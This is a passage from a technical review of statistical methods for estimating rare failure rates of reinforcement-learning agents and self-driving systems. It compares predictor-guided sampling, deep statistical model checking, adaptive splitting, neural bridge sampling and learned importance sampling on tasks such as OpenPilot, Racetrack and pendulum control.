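In the table, an estimate counts as good enough when it has a 95% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value. Uesato and colleagues measured the true values separately, with 5 million plain episodes for Driving and 20 million for Humanoid. The standard is loose, since plain Monte Carlo meets it with about five expected failures, when its relative error is still around 45%.

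The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed by a factor of 14 for Driving and 34 for Humanoid, much less than in the search for a single failure. An estimate has to include every kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can succeed by returning to one weak spot. The reduction was still enough to distinguish between the 50 Humanoid versions. The version chosen with the predictor was less than a third as likely to fail as the one chosen by plain Monte Carlo.

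The more v varies between starting conditions, the more the method can save. The corridor agent always starts at position 10, so the method has no starting condition to choose and cannot help. It would help only a little with a car whose crashes usually happen because another driver swerves mid-episode. The program controls nothing after the start, whereas splitting can concentrate on moments like the swerve.

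Uesato and colleagues decided against subset simulation and similar methods because the failure signal they had was only yes or no. But a simulator usually provides a continuous measure too. For Humanoid, the height of the head would be an obvious score to try, and a predictor trained on intermediate states could supply another. Their own method has the advantage of never needing to save or restore a state mid-episode, so it could also work on a real robot if someone can set up the chosen starting conditions.

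### Do strong and weak agents fail in the same situations?

The predictor is useful only if the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where earlier versions failed. If it fails in situations that earlier versions handled well, the program will seldom test those situations, and most estimates of its failure rate will be too low.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting conditions that had caused failures in training, with mixed results. On Humanoid, this found a failure after a median of 10,000 episodes, eleven times sooner than random testing. But one of the five agents passed every repeated condition, even though it still failed from others. In Driving, the agent had trained on tracks with sharper bends than those in the test. Fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that the test could produce, and the finished agent passed all of these. Agents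 can evidently learn to handle the cases they failed, so a predictor has to generalise from these to similar ones.

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, relied on the same assumption. Their program, Indago, repeatedly alters a starting condition to raise its predicted risk, rather than picking from a random batch. On parking, humanoid and driving tasks, it found 50% more failures than Uesato and colleagues' sampling method. However, Indago is a falsification tool, so it searches for failures without estimating how often they occur.

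Xu and colleagues later tested the assumption more directly by running finished agents from starting conditions recorded during their training. They repeated 4,547 conditions for a parking agent. The outcome changed from failure to success in 71 conditions and from success to failure in 20, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. By these figures, about 60% of the old failures had disappeared, and nearly a third of the finished agent's failures came from conditions that an earlier version had passed.

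The training record was still informative, because conditions that had caused a failure before were more than 80 times as likely to cause one as conditions that had not. But a predictor that learned from the record alone could easily underestimate the risk from the conditions that caused the new failures. It is also unclear how far this result applies to an agent that fails once in 100,000 episodes, since such an agent may have corrected most of its earlier versions' mistakes.

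Failures in training can also be a poor guide to failures in use, as *BlinkMimic* (2026) found when training a humanoid robot to copy recorded movements. The training program adds noise to the robot's actions, varies the physics at random, and runs a different policy from the averaged one that the robot will use. Some movements fail only because of the noise and varied physics, and others fail only without them. *BlinkMimic* regularly tests the averaged policy under the conditions of use, and bases 15% of its training restarts on the results. Uesato and colleagues' predictor takes the amount of noise as an input, which should help with failures that noise makes more common, but it can't learn about failures that never happened in training.

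### Safeguards against a poor predictor

Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside the predictor, giving each half the episodes. If plain Monte Carlo finds several failures, the engineer uses its estimate; otherwise, the engineer uses the predictor's. At worst, this takes twice as many episodes as plain Monte Carlo alone.

Choosing between the two estimates based on their results biases the final answer slightly upward. If "several" means three and the predictor's estimate is itself unbiased, the final answer is at most 27% too high on average. More seriously, when failures are so rare that plain Monte Carlo finds none, the answer comes from the predictor alone, with nothing to check it against.

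They give two further reasons for confidence. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it. For Humanoid, they designed the network to give a higher failure probability to poses unlike any in its training data, so those poses still receive some tests.

Two papers from 2026, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* and *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, build the protection into the choice of starting conditions. They use a defensive mixture, which draws some conditions from the ordinary distribution and the rest from one that favours failures. If half the conditions come from the ordinary distribution, no failure can have a weight above 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain Monte Carlo. Running two separate tests has the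 same worst case, but the mixture gives a single unbiased estimate and leaves no choice to make afterwards.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* applies this to Go2, a four-legged robot that failed in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 280,000 runs to see 100 failures. A defensive mixture limits the damage from a poor predictor, but the estimate still omits any kind of failure that neither the predictor nor the ordinary half of the test has found.

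### Plain sampling with a stated confidence

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues took a simpler approach in *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020). Statistical model checking runs random simulations of a formally specified system and estimates how often some property holds, with a confidence interval. Here the system is a trained agent in its environment, and each simulation is an episode. The model checker passes the network a state and receives an action, without examining the network's internals.

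The user sets a margin of error and a confidence level, such as ±0.01 with 95% confidence. Running 18,445 episodes is enough to meet those two settings, whatever the failure probability is. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average is likely to be from its true value.

The experiments used Racetrack, a pencil-and-paper game in which a car moves across a grid. On each turn, the player can change the car's speed by at most one square in each direction, and the car has to reach the finish without hitting a wall. Each change of speed had a 20% chance of having no effect, to imitate a slippery road. The program repeated its test from every square on the track and displayed the results as a coloured map.

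The maps showed weaknesses that an average over the whole track would hide. Crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1 on one small track, but above 0.5 over large parts of two others. On one track, 20,000 extra training episodes slightly raised the average reward, but afterwards the car reached the finish less than a quarter of the time from one area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, an agent that had always trained from the starting line found a way round the bottom and never learned to drive the top half.

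These failure probabilities are large enough for plain sampling to measure them well. But for an agent like the one in the corridor, a margin of ±0.01 is useless, because it is about 590 times the probability being estimated.

*PyDSMC*, by Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, made the method available in 2025 for any simulator that uses Gymnasium, the standard interface between reinforcement-learning agents and their environments. Earlier tools needed a formal model. By default, PyDSMC runs episodes until the margin of error is 5% of the estimate, with 95% confidence. That takes about 152,000 episodes for a failure probability of 1 in 100, 1.5 million for 1 in 1,000, and 91 million for the corridor agent. At one second per episode, these tests last 42 hours, 18 days and nearly three years. On a single machine of that speed, plain sampling becomes impractical at failure rates somewhat below 1 in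 1,000.

Rare failures can also make the program stop much too early. By default, PyDSMC uses standard intervals based on the bell curve, whose width depends on the variation in the results. If no episode fails, there is no variation, so the width is zero and the program stops as though it had reached the requested accuracy. This happened in one of Gros and colleagues' own examples, in which an agent has to avoid moving obstacles on a grid. After 1,000 episodes, PyDSMC reported a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. By the rule of three, the results are consistent with a probability of up to 0.3%.

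PyDSMC also offers what its makers call sound methods, including the Clopper–Pearson interval described earlier. Anyone testing for rare failures should select one of these. The crash-probability example on the tool's own page, for the July 2026 version, still has the sound option turned off. When a test finds no failures, a sound interval still gives a valid upper limit on the failure probability, but it does not make failures easier to find.

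PyDSMC provides more evidence that training records are a poor guide to how the finished agent performs. Gros and colleagues paused training at intervals and tested the current policy without the random exploratory actions that help an agent learn. In most of the cases they show, the average reward recorded during training lay outside the confidence interval from these tests. The two measures also peaked at different times, so an engineer who chose the policy with the best training record could get one that performed well below the agent's best.

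### Improving an agent and measuring it

Tests of this kind can also guide training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Through Regret and State Restorations in Evaluation Stages* (Gros, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presents RARE, a method that saves promising states during training and regularly uses deep statistical model checking to measure how well the agent does from each. RARE then estimates the regret, the gap between the agent's present performance and the best it could achieve. Since the best possible performance is unknown, RARE uses the best result so far from similar states. One version restarts more training episodes from states with high regret, and another gives those episodes more influence on the network.

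On one Racetrack map, the agent trained with RARE reached the finish with probability 0.74, compared with 0.50 for standard deep Q-learning and 0.65 for Go-Explore. Like RARE, Go-Explore restarts from saved states, but it favours those it has seldom visited.

RARE and splitting both save states and run extra episodes from them, but they need different states. Suppose a car is sliding towards a wall and even a perfect driver would crash half the time. If the agent already drives that well, the state has low regret, and more practice from it would help little. But the state has a high failure probability, so splitting should make many copies of it. RARE uses its extra episodes to change the policy, so it doesn't need to weight them to match their natural frequency, whereas an estimate of the failure probability would be wrong without those weights.

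Gros and colleagues write that RARE is hard to compare with splitting because splitting assumes knowledge of the state space. Splitting with carefully designed thresholds does, but adaptive splitting needs only a score and a simulator that can restart from saved states. RARE already has such a simulator, and its evaluations could help train a score. An engineer could therefore use the same saved states for both RARE and splitting, as long as the final estimate comes from new runs of the finished policy. Each round of training changes the policy and with it the Markov chain, so a failure probability measured before the last round describes a different agent.

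## Splitting applied to driving policies, from 2019

Unlike Uesato and colleagues' method, which chooses starting conditions, splitting can add simulations partway through an episode. This helps only if the rest of the episode involves some randomness, and in a driving simulator it often doesn't.

### When every copy repeats its parent

A trained agent may encounter no randomness during an episode, unlike a neutron in a radiation shield, which keeps colliding at random. Engineers usually switch off the agent's random exploratory actions after training, so the network always gives the same action in the same state. If the physics and the other road users are also deterministic, the starting conditions determine the whole episode.

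Every state then has a failure probability of 0 or 1. A car ten metres from a pedestrian is certain to hit or certain to miss, and nine copies of it will all do the same. The estimate stays unbiased, but it is no more precise than plain Monte Carlo and takes more computing.

In the general setting Corso and colleagues describe, only disturbances can change the outcome once the system and its environment are fixed. An engineer can supply these disturbances in two ways.

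One way to make the copies diverge is to add noise at each step, for example to the sensor readings. Each copy then gets new noise from the moment of copying, and splitting works as it does in the corridor. This assumes that the noise matches real disturbances in size and duration. Suppose a camera misses a parked lorry in 10% of its images. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 10 billion. If they all happen on the one approach in ten when the sun is low, the chance is 1 in 10, though both models match the 10% average. If an engineer adds noise only to make the copies diverge, the estimate describes the policy with that noise, which may fail more or less often than the policy without it.

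The other way is to keep the simulator deterministic and change the scenario's random inputs, such as the weather and the starting positions. Subset simulation does this and reruns each altered scenario from the beginning. It assumes that someone can give realistic probabilities for all the inputs and that no other factors matter. The same inputs must also produce the same episode every time, or a scenario that passed a threshold once might not pass it again.

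*Rare Event Simulation* (2015) presents splitting as subset simulation with one change: it draws new inputs for the time after the copying point instead of using a Markov chain to move the whole set of inputs. If the inputs arrive one after another, like gusts of wind, an engineer can use either method.

### OpenPilot on a simulated motorway

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) changed the inputs in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. They tested OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from Comma AI. Neural networks interpret its camera images, and a conventional planner then chooses a path. OpenPilot had already driven more than 10 million miles on public roads, but there were no rigorous figures on its safety.

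OpenPilot's components run in parallel and exchange messages, so the order of events can differ between two runs of the same scenario. Norden and colleagues forced the control components to run one after another and to follow the CARLA simulator's clock. CARLA could not simulate radar, so their version had none, and a car with radar might have avoided some of the crashes.

In each episode, OpenPilot and five other cars drive for up to ten seconds along a one-kilometre stretch of road. A scenario consists of 426 numbers. Four describe the weather, and 18 describe the starting positions and speeds. The remaining 404 are weights in a neural network that drives the other five cars. This network is a model of human drivers from *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018). The five cars share these weights within an episode, so the test never mixes one reckless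 driver with four careful ones.

The importance function was the shortest time to collision during the episode. Time to collision is how long two cars would take to touch if both kept their current velocities. Norden and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which includes some very near misses. OpenPilot failed in about 1 in 10,000 episodes, which they converted to one failure per 1,250 miles because an episode covers about 200 metres. That figure applies to roads where every 200 metres resembles the scenario, with five other cars nearby and the same mixture of weather.

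They ran adaptive multilevel splitting seven times, with 450 initial scenarios each time, and ran plain Monte Carlo with the same number of simulations. They computed the reference value from about 160,000 plain Monte Carlo simulations. These would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of around 25%.

Splitting reduced the variance by up to a factor of ten for the rarest events. For events more common than 1 in 1,000, plain Monte Carlo did better. Theory predicts a similar pattern, because every attempted change to a scenario takes a complete simulation. If each round discards 10% of the scenarios and attempts ten changes to each replacement, the ideal variance formula implies that splitting is about 12 times as efficient as plain Monte Carlo at a probability of 1 in 10,000, twice as efficient at 1 in 1,000, and less than half as efficient at 1 in 100.

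The paper's headline saving, a factor of about 100, also required importance sampling, using a generative model that Norden and colleagues trained on the dangerous scenarios splitting had found. The factor of 100 takes into account the simulations used for splitting.

### Equally close but not equally in danger

Time to collision is a better score than distance because it takes speed into account, but it ignores what the policy is about to do. Suppose two cars are each 20 metres behind a slower vehicle and closing at 10 metres per second, so both have a time to collision of two seconds. One car's camera has a clear view of the vehicle, and gentle braking, at 2.5 metres per second squared, will prevent a crash. Low sun has blinded the other car's camera, so its policy may not brake.

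Norden and colleagues found a crash of the second kind. The vision system correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the vehicle ahead, but the planner used that uncertainty poorly. It relied on the average estimated position, which had shifted well forward, and accelerated into the vehicle. A score based on time to collision would rank the two cars equally until the blinded one sped up.

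The score can also miss danger. Suppose two cars are each following a vehicle at the same speed, 30 metres per second, one at a distance of 5 metres and the other at 50. Both times to collision are infinite because neither gap is closing. If the vehicles in front brake hard and the followers brake equally hard one second later, each follower needs 30 metres more to stop than the vehicle ahead. The first crashes, and the second stops with 20 metres to spare.

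How much this matters depends on where the randomness comes from. If the program copies cars partway through an episode, a poor score gives too many copies to the car that can see. If it changes the inputs of whole scenarios, enough random changes can correct the balance, but only if they lead from one kind of danger to another. The failures in Norden and colleagues' test formed four groups, which combined sun or rain with low or high relative speed. A scenario in bright sun may need several changes at once to become a dangerous one in heavy rain, and the scenarios in between may not be dangerous enough to keep. A learned importance function could help in both cases if its inputs included the camera's uncertainty.

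### Neural bridge sampling

Ordinary splitting treats all scenarios that fall short of a threshold alike, and its random changes are as likely to make a scenario safer as more dangerous. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual weighting. Let f(x) be the safety score of scenario x, with failure at γ or below. The weight is

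w(x) = exp(−β · (f(x) − γ)) if x is safe, and w(x) = 1 if it fails.

When β is 0, every scenario has weight 1, as in plain Monte Carlo. When β is 1, a scenario that misses failure by one unit has weight 0.37, and one that misses by three has weight 0.05. As β rises, the weight concentrates on failures. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 scenarios in the ordinary way and simulate them.
2. Raise β until the average ratio of new weight to old weight falls to 0.3, or by less if enough of the scenarios will then fail.
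3. Resample the scenarios in proportion to those ratios.
4. Change each scenario eight times by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This treats the scenario as a ball rolling over a landscape whose slope depends partly on the gradient of f, so the changes tend to lead towards danger. A rule for accepting or rejecting each change keeps the distribution correct.
5. Train a normalising flow, a neural network that can run in both directions, to map the current scenarios onto a standard bell curve. The next round makes its changes in the mapped space, where a long, twisted region of dangerous scenarios becomes rounder and easier to explore.
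6. Repeat from step 2 until a set fraction of the scenarios fail.

Each round also estimates the factor by which the total weight has shrunk. Without the flow, this is

(average of √(new weight / old weight) over the old scenarios) ÷ (average of √(old weight / new weight) over the new scenarios).

The failure probability is the product of these factors and the final fraction of failures. Using both sets of scenarios makes each factor more accurate, provided the two sets overlap. The flow increases the overlap by mapping both sets onto nearly the same bell curve, and the formula must then correct for how much the mapping stretches the space. Dividing one average by another introduces a small bias, so the proof of accuracy applies only when there are many scenarios and many changes.

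Sinha and colleagues tested a neural network on MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that this network always earns a reward above 90 if the car starts at rest within a certain range of positions. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting speed, the reward was 90 or less in 1.6 of every 100,000 episodes.

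They also compared two neural agents on CarRacing, where 24 random numbers determine the shape of the track. A run counted as a failure if its reward was 150 or less. The agents had almost the same average reward, 903 and 899, but in 2 million plain simulations each, the first failed about 2.6 times as often as the second. Last, they compared two rocket designs, which had to land within 15 metres of a target despite random gusts.

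The table gives the relative error of each method, measured over ten trials with about the same number of simulations.

| Test | True probability | Simulations per trial | Plain Monte Carlo | Adaptive splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 101,000 | 49% | 74% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 105% | 18% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 71,000 | 29% | 12% | 9% |
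| CarRacing, first agent | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 104% | 101% | 48% |
| CarRacing, second agent | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 101,000 | 98% | 90% | 35% |

Under ideal conditions, adaptive splitting would have had a relative error of 11% or 12% in every row. It came close for the rockets, but on the driving tasks it was no better than plain Monte Carlo. Sinha and colleagues attribute its poor result on MountainCar to the irregular shape of the failure region, which random changes explore badly. Ten trials are too few to support their conclusion that splitting did worse there than plain Monte Carlo. With only 1.6 failures expected per trial, plain Monte Carlo should have a relative error of 79%, so its measured 49% was probably low by chance.

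Neural bridge sampling was the most accurate method in every row, though its errors on the driving tasks were still large. For the second CarRacing agent, it used 101,000 simulations, and plain Monte Carlo would need about 860,000 to match its accuracy. For the first agent, it used 91,000, and plain Monte Carlo would need only about 175,000.

The method also suits parallel computers. It can run 1,000 simulations at once and needed about ten rounds per trial, while adaptive splitting took around a hundred rounds and could run only 80 or 90 at once. But it needs the gradient of f, which many driving simulators cannot calculate, including CarRacing, because its agents see rendered images. Sinha and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to recent simulations and used that model's gradient instead, so a bad fit could slow the method down.

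### Scoring by how nearly a car breaks a rule

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) added noise at each step so they could copy cars partway through an episode. They tested a driving system that detects obstacles by laser scanner, tracks them, and replans its path ten times a second. In the simulator CommonRoad, the car had four seconds to change lanes around a stationary obstacle while two other vehicles moved into its way.

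The starting positions and the traffic are the same in every run. The only randomness comes from a model of the detector's errors, which Innes and Ramamoorthy fitted to 65,500 entries from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The model takes an obstacle's position, size and visibility, and predicts how likely the detector is to miss it and how far off its measured position will be. The noise is realistic in that it depends on the situation, so a partly hidden car can be harder to detect than one in plain view.

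A failure here means breaking a traffic rule, whether or not the car crashes. Innes and Ramamoorthy used four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Each rule has a robustness, which measures how far the car is from breaking it and is negative if the car has broken it. For "the gap always exceeds the safe distance", the robustness is the smallest value so far of the gap minus the safe distance. If two conditions must both hold, the robustness is the smaller of their values.

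Suppose the margin over the safe distance is 12, 7, 4 and then 6 metres at successive steps. The robustness so far is 12, 7, 4 and 4. If the next threshold is 5, the program copies the car at the third step, when the robustness first falls below 5. It stores the intermediate values for each run so that it does not have to recalculate them whenever the threshold changes.

This score can be calculated automatically from the rule, but it depends on the units. Suppose a rule requires both a safe distance and a speed below a limit. Car A has 3 metres and 0.5 metres per second to spare, and car B has 1 metre and 2 metres per second. The robustness is the smaller of the two numbers, which is 0.5 for A and 1 for B, so A appears closer to breaking the rule. With speeds in kilometres per hour, the values become 1.8 and 1, and B appears closer. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large numerical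 values can dominate the robustness, and that rescaling them requires knowing their ranges.

Innes and Ramamoorthy started with 250 runs and discarded 25 per round. The table shows their results over five repetitions, in violations per 1,000 episodes, with the reported margins. The reference values come from 100,000 plain simulations.

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain Monte Carlo, 250 runs |
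|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 9.1 | 8.8 ± 6.2 | 12 ± 4.0 |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 2.0 | 1.5 ± 2.1 | 0 |
| Do not hold up traffic | 3.6 | 4.7 ± 3.4 | 0 |
| Do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 0.048 | 0.35 ± 1.8 | 0 |

The comparison is unfair to plain Monte Carlo, which had only 250 runs per repetition. Splitting discards 25 of its 250 runs each round and needs about 1,400 to 2,600 runs in total to reach these probabilities, although many of them are partial. With that many full episodes, plain Monte Carlo would typically find about 12, 3 and 6 violations of the first three rules, enough for rough estimates. Its estimate of zero for holding up traffic was also bad luck, because with a true rate of 3.6 per 1,000, five repetitions of 250 runs have only about a 1% chance of showing no violations.

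Splitting is most needed for the fourth rule, because 2,600 plain Monte Carlo runs would probably include no violations of it. For that rule, the splitting estimate was about seven times the reference value, with a margin five times the estimate. The reference is also uncertain, since it rests on about five violations. Innes and Ramamoorthy also tried two forms of importance sampling. Both gave estimates at least a thousand times too low for the first three rules and zero for the fourth.

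They report that the results depended heavily on how many runs they discarded per round. For the rule broken least often, discarding too few or too many often led to extinctions, rounds in which every run had the same score and none could be copied. Such ties are likely when robustness is the score, because a copy that never comes closer to breaking the rule finishes with the score it inherited, which is 4 in the example above. After several rounds, the whole population may descend from one near miss that no run has improved on.

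### A comparison with subset simulation

A driving engineer may have both a simple, fast simulator and a detailed, slow one. *Multi-Level Multi-Fidelity Methods for Path Integral and Safe Control* (Wang, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) combines models that differ in both their time steps and their number of variables. In the paper's safety test, the method corrects the simplest model's estimate with the same sum of differences that Aylwin and Pinto use. The models have to use the same random numbers, because Wang and colleagues show that independent ones give a higher variance than plain Monte Carlo.

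Their test system has five variables that start at 1 and drift towards 0 with random noise. It is safe if none of them falls below 0 within one unit of time. The simplest model includes one variable, and the full model includes all five. They assumed that running the full model took 500 times as much computing as running the simplest. They measured the true answer with 100 million plain simulations. For the same amount of computing, their method had a smaller error than subset simulation, plain Monte Carlo, or methods that varied only the time step or only the number of variables.

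Failure is common in this system, however. From the stated parameters, the chance of staying safe is only about 0.2, which plain Monte Carlo can measure to within 10% in about 400 runs. Subset simulation had little advantage here because its first threshold was 0.8, and all five variables would drift below that even without noise. A fair test for driving would need a system that fails less than once in 1,000 episodes, the range where Norden and colleagues found that splitting outperformed plain Monte Carlo.

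## Importance sampling that steers the environment, from 2021

Splitting keeps the simulator's probabilities unchanged and copies the particles that drift towards failure. The main alternative, importance sampling, changes the probabilities so that failure becomes common, then weights each episode to correct for the change. Uesato and colleagues did this once per episode, when they chose the starting condition. Later methods do it at every step, for example by making strong gusts more likely when the agent is least able to cope with them.

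### The perfect change of probabilities

Let P(x, y) be the true probability of moving from state x to state y, and Q(x, y) the altered one. The program runs episodes under Q and weights each one by the product of P(x, y)/Q(x, y) over all its steps. The estimate is the total weight of the failed episodes divided by the number of episodes. *Path-ZVA* (Reijsbergen, de Boer and colleagues, 2018) explains that this estimate is unbiased provided Q allows every step that P allows on the way to failure.

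The best possible choice is

Q(x, y) = P(x, y) · v(y)/v(x).

For each x these probabilities add up to 1, because the sum of P(x, y) · v(y) over y is v(x). A step to a state twice as dangerous as the present one becomes twice as likely, and a step into the goal, where v = 0, never happens. Every episode therefore ends in failure. Each step multiplies the weight by v(x)/v(y), and the intermediate values cancel, which leaves v at the start divided by v at failure. Since v is 1 at failure, every episode has a weight of exactly p, so the estimate has zero variance and needs only one episode.

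The perfect change depends on the number it is meant to find, as *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) points out, but it still describes what an approximate method should aim for. *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks* (2008) identifies the perfectly altered process as the original process conditioned on the rare event, so its failures look exactly like natural ones. For continuous random motion, *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control* (Du, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the equivalent rule, Doob's h-transform, which adds a push in the direction in which log v rises. The push is stronger where log v rises faster.

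When v is known only approximately, the program multiplies each P(x, y) by the approximate v(y) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Reijsbergen and colleagues approximate v from the most likely sequences of component failures in a machine whose parts rarely break and are quick to repair. A neural policy has no list of parts, so later methods use simulations to learn how to change the probabilities.

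### Steering the corridor well and badly

In the corridor, v roughly triples with each position closer to failure. The perfect change therefore raises the probability of a step towards failure from 0.25 to about 0.75. That probability rises near the goal and reaches 1 at position 19, where a step towards the goal would end the episode in success.

Swapping 0.75 and 0.25 everywhere is almost as good. Each step towards failure then multiplies the weight by 1/3, and each step back multiplies it by 3. Every failing path from position 10 has ten more steps towards failure than away from it, so its weight is 3⁻¹⁰, or 1/59,049. With the swap, the agent fails with probability 59,049/59,050. Multiplying this probability by the weight gives a mean of exactly 1/59,050, and a single episode has a relative error of 0.4%.

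Other amounts of steering work less well:

| Probability of a step towards failure | Episodes that fail | Episodes needed for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (true value) | 1 in 59,050 | 5,904,900 |
| 0.5 | half | about 1,970 |
| 0.75 | all but 1 in 59,050 | 1 |
| 0.95 | practically all | none suffices: infinite variance |

When the probability of stepping toward failure is set to 0.95, about 60% of episodes go straight to failure, and each of these has a weight of less than a tenth of the true answer. Without steering, only about 6% of failures go straight, and the rest wander on the way. The program seldom simulates these wandering paths, so it has to give them very large weights when it does. An estimate from 1,000 episodes is typically about a third too low. The variance becomes infinite once the probability of stepping toward failure exceeds about 0.836.

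The agent fails slightly more often at 0.95 than at 0.75, so a high failure rate in the altered simulator is not evidence that the estimate is good. Dean and Dupuis warn that a badly chosen change can be much worse than plain Monte Carlo, and that the instability may appear only after a massive amount of data. In *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026) allow only altered distributions with finite variance, but add that even this does not guarantee a stable estimate from a fixed number of samples.

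### Accelerated Policy Evaluation

Nobody can write down P(x, y) for a driving simulator, but an engineer often knows the probabilities of the disturbances that go into it, such as sensor errors or another driver's acceleration. If the program alters only the probabilities of these disturbances, the simulator's response to them is unchanged and cancels out of the weight. The weight is then the product, over all steps, of each disturbance's true probability divided by its altered probability.

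Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, treat the source of the disturbances as an adversary that learns to make the agent fail. Their method, Accelerated Policy Evaluation, learns v and the altered probabilities together. After each step from x to y it does the following, with v set to 1 at failure and 0 at every other ending:

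1. Compute the step's weight ρ, the true probability of the disturbance divided by its altered probability.
2. Move the estimate of v(x) a little way towards ρ · v(y).
3. Set the altered probability of that disturbance to its true probability times v(y)/v(x), but never below a small minimum, and rescale.

The second step is temporal-difference learning with a correction, as in Frank and colleagues' work on accidents. The third step is the perfect change, with the current estimate of v in place of its true value. Xu and colleagues prove that both estimates converge to the right values when there are finitely many states and disturbances.

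The first test used a small grid where an agent trained by deep Q-learning has to reach a square without touching moving lava. The agent fails in about 4 of every 1,000 episodes. Plain Monte Carlo took about 19,300 episodes before its estimate settled, and the new method took about 550. That is about 35 times fewer episodes, but each was roughly four times as long, so the new method used about nine times fewer simulation steps.

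For continuous states, the method represents v with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that works well with little data, and the altered probabilities with a normalising flow. One test was a left turn across traffic, in which a car keeps a constant speed and the randomness comes from another vehicle's behaviour. The true crash probability was 1.70 in a million. Training started from a wider distribution than the true one, because otherwise there would have been no crashes to learn from. After training, 75% of episodes ended in a crash, and the estimate settled within about 1,000 episodes. Plain Monte Carlo would need 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of at least one crash.

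The estimates varied widely, averaging 2.78 in a million over five repetitions with a standard deviation of 2.88 in a million, so a single run gives little more than the order of magnitude. In a lunar-landing test with a failure probability of 1.3 in 1,000, the method's estimates had a standard deviation of 1.28 in 1,000, compared with 0.42 in 1,000 for plain Monte Carlo, although Xu and colleagues write that their method varied less.

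The intersection test also shows that a method can produce many crashes and still estimate their probability badly. A version of the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits the altered probabilities to the most dangerous episodes so far, produced even more crashes than Accelerated Policy Evaluation, but its estimate was practically zero in all five repetitions. Xu and colleagues suspect that it had concentrated on a few kinds of crash and missed the rest, a problem that *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage.

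Another weakness is that the method uses the learned value of v at the starting state as its estimate, so any error in learning that value becomes an error in the estimate. A safer procedure is to stop training, freeze the altered probabilities, and average the weights of new episodes. This average is unbiased as long as the altered disturbances can still produce every failure.

### Treating the disturbances as a policy

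Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, train a network that takes the state and outputs a distribution over disturbances. This is a policy in the reinforcement-learning sense, with the environment as the agent, and they call it a proposal. Their first method resembles policy-gradient learning, which makes actions that worked well more probable:

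1. Simulate 200 episodes under the current proposal.
2. Sort them by how close they came to failure, and set a temporary threshold so that a fixed fraction count as failures. The threshold never goes beyond real failure.
3. Weight each episode by the ratio of its true to its altered probability.
4. Adjust the network to make the disturbances in the temporary failures more probable, in proportion to those weights.
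5. Repeat. At the end, average the weights of the real failures over all the episodes from every round.

The temporary threshold plays the same part as in adaptive splitting, because early rounds may contain no real failures to learn from.

The second method resembles value-based learning. It trains a network to predict the chance of failure after each possible disturbance, then multiplies each disturbance's true probability by that chance divided by v(x). If each disturbance fully determines the next state, this is again the perfect change.

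They tested both on a pendulum that a rule-based controller tries to keep upright for 20 steps while random torques push it. The pendulum can fall left or right. The failure probability was 2.53 in 100,000 when the torques had five possible values and 1.96 in 100,000 when they had a continuous range. Each trial used 50,000 episodes, which would contain about one failure on average under plain Monte Carlo. The table gives the average error over ten trials, as a percentage of the true probability.

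| Method | Proposals | Five torques | Continuous torques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | none | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy, ignoring the state | 1 | 51% | 52% |
| Policy-gradient | 1 | 22% | 51% |
| Policy-gradient | 2 | 18% | 10% |
| Policy-gradient | 4 | 11% | 14% |
| Value-based | 1 | 43% | 56% |
| Value-based | 2 | 35% | 30% |

With continuous torques, the single policy-gradient proposal learned to push the pendulum over on one side only, so it missed about half of the failures and its estimates were 51% too low. The estimates had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points across repetitions, so their close agreement did not reveal the error.

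To solve this, the method trains several proposals at once. It assigns each episode to the proposal most likely to have produced it and trains each proposal only on its assigned episodes, so one specialises in falls to the left and another in falls to the right. It weights an episode by dividing its true probability by the average of its probabilities under all the proposals. An episode that is almost impossible under one proposal then gets a moderate weight as long as it is likely under another.

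The value-based proposals did not specialise in this way, probably because both trained on the same stored data. Adding the ordinary distribution as a defensive proposal did not help either, since it almost never produces a failure. The lowest errors, of 10% or 11%, are about as large as the uncertainty in the reference values, which come from 5 million plain episodes with roughly 100 failures. Corso and colleagues report that both methods failed in early trials with many disturbances per step.

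### A softer target

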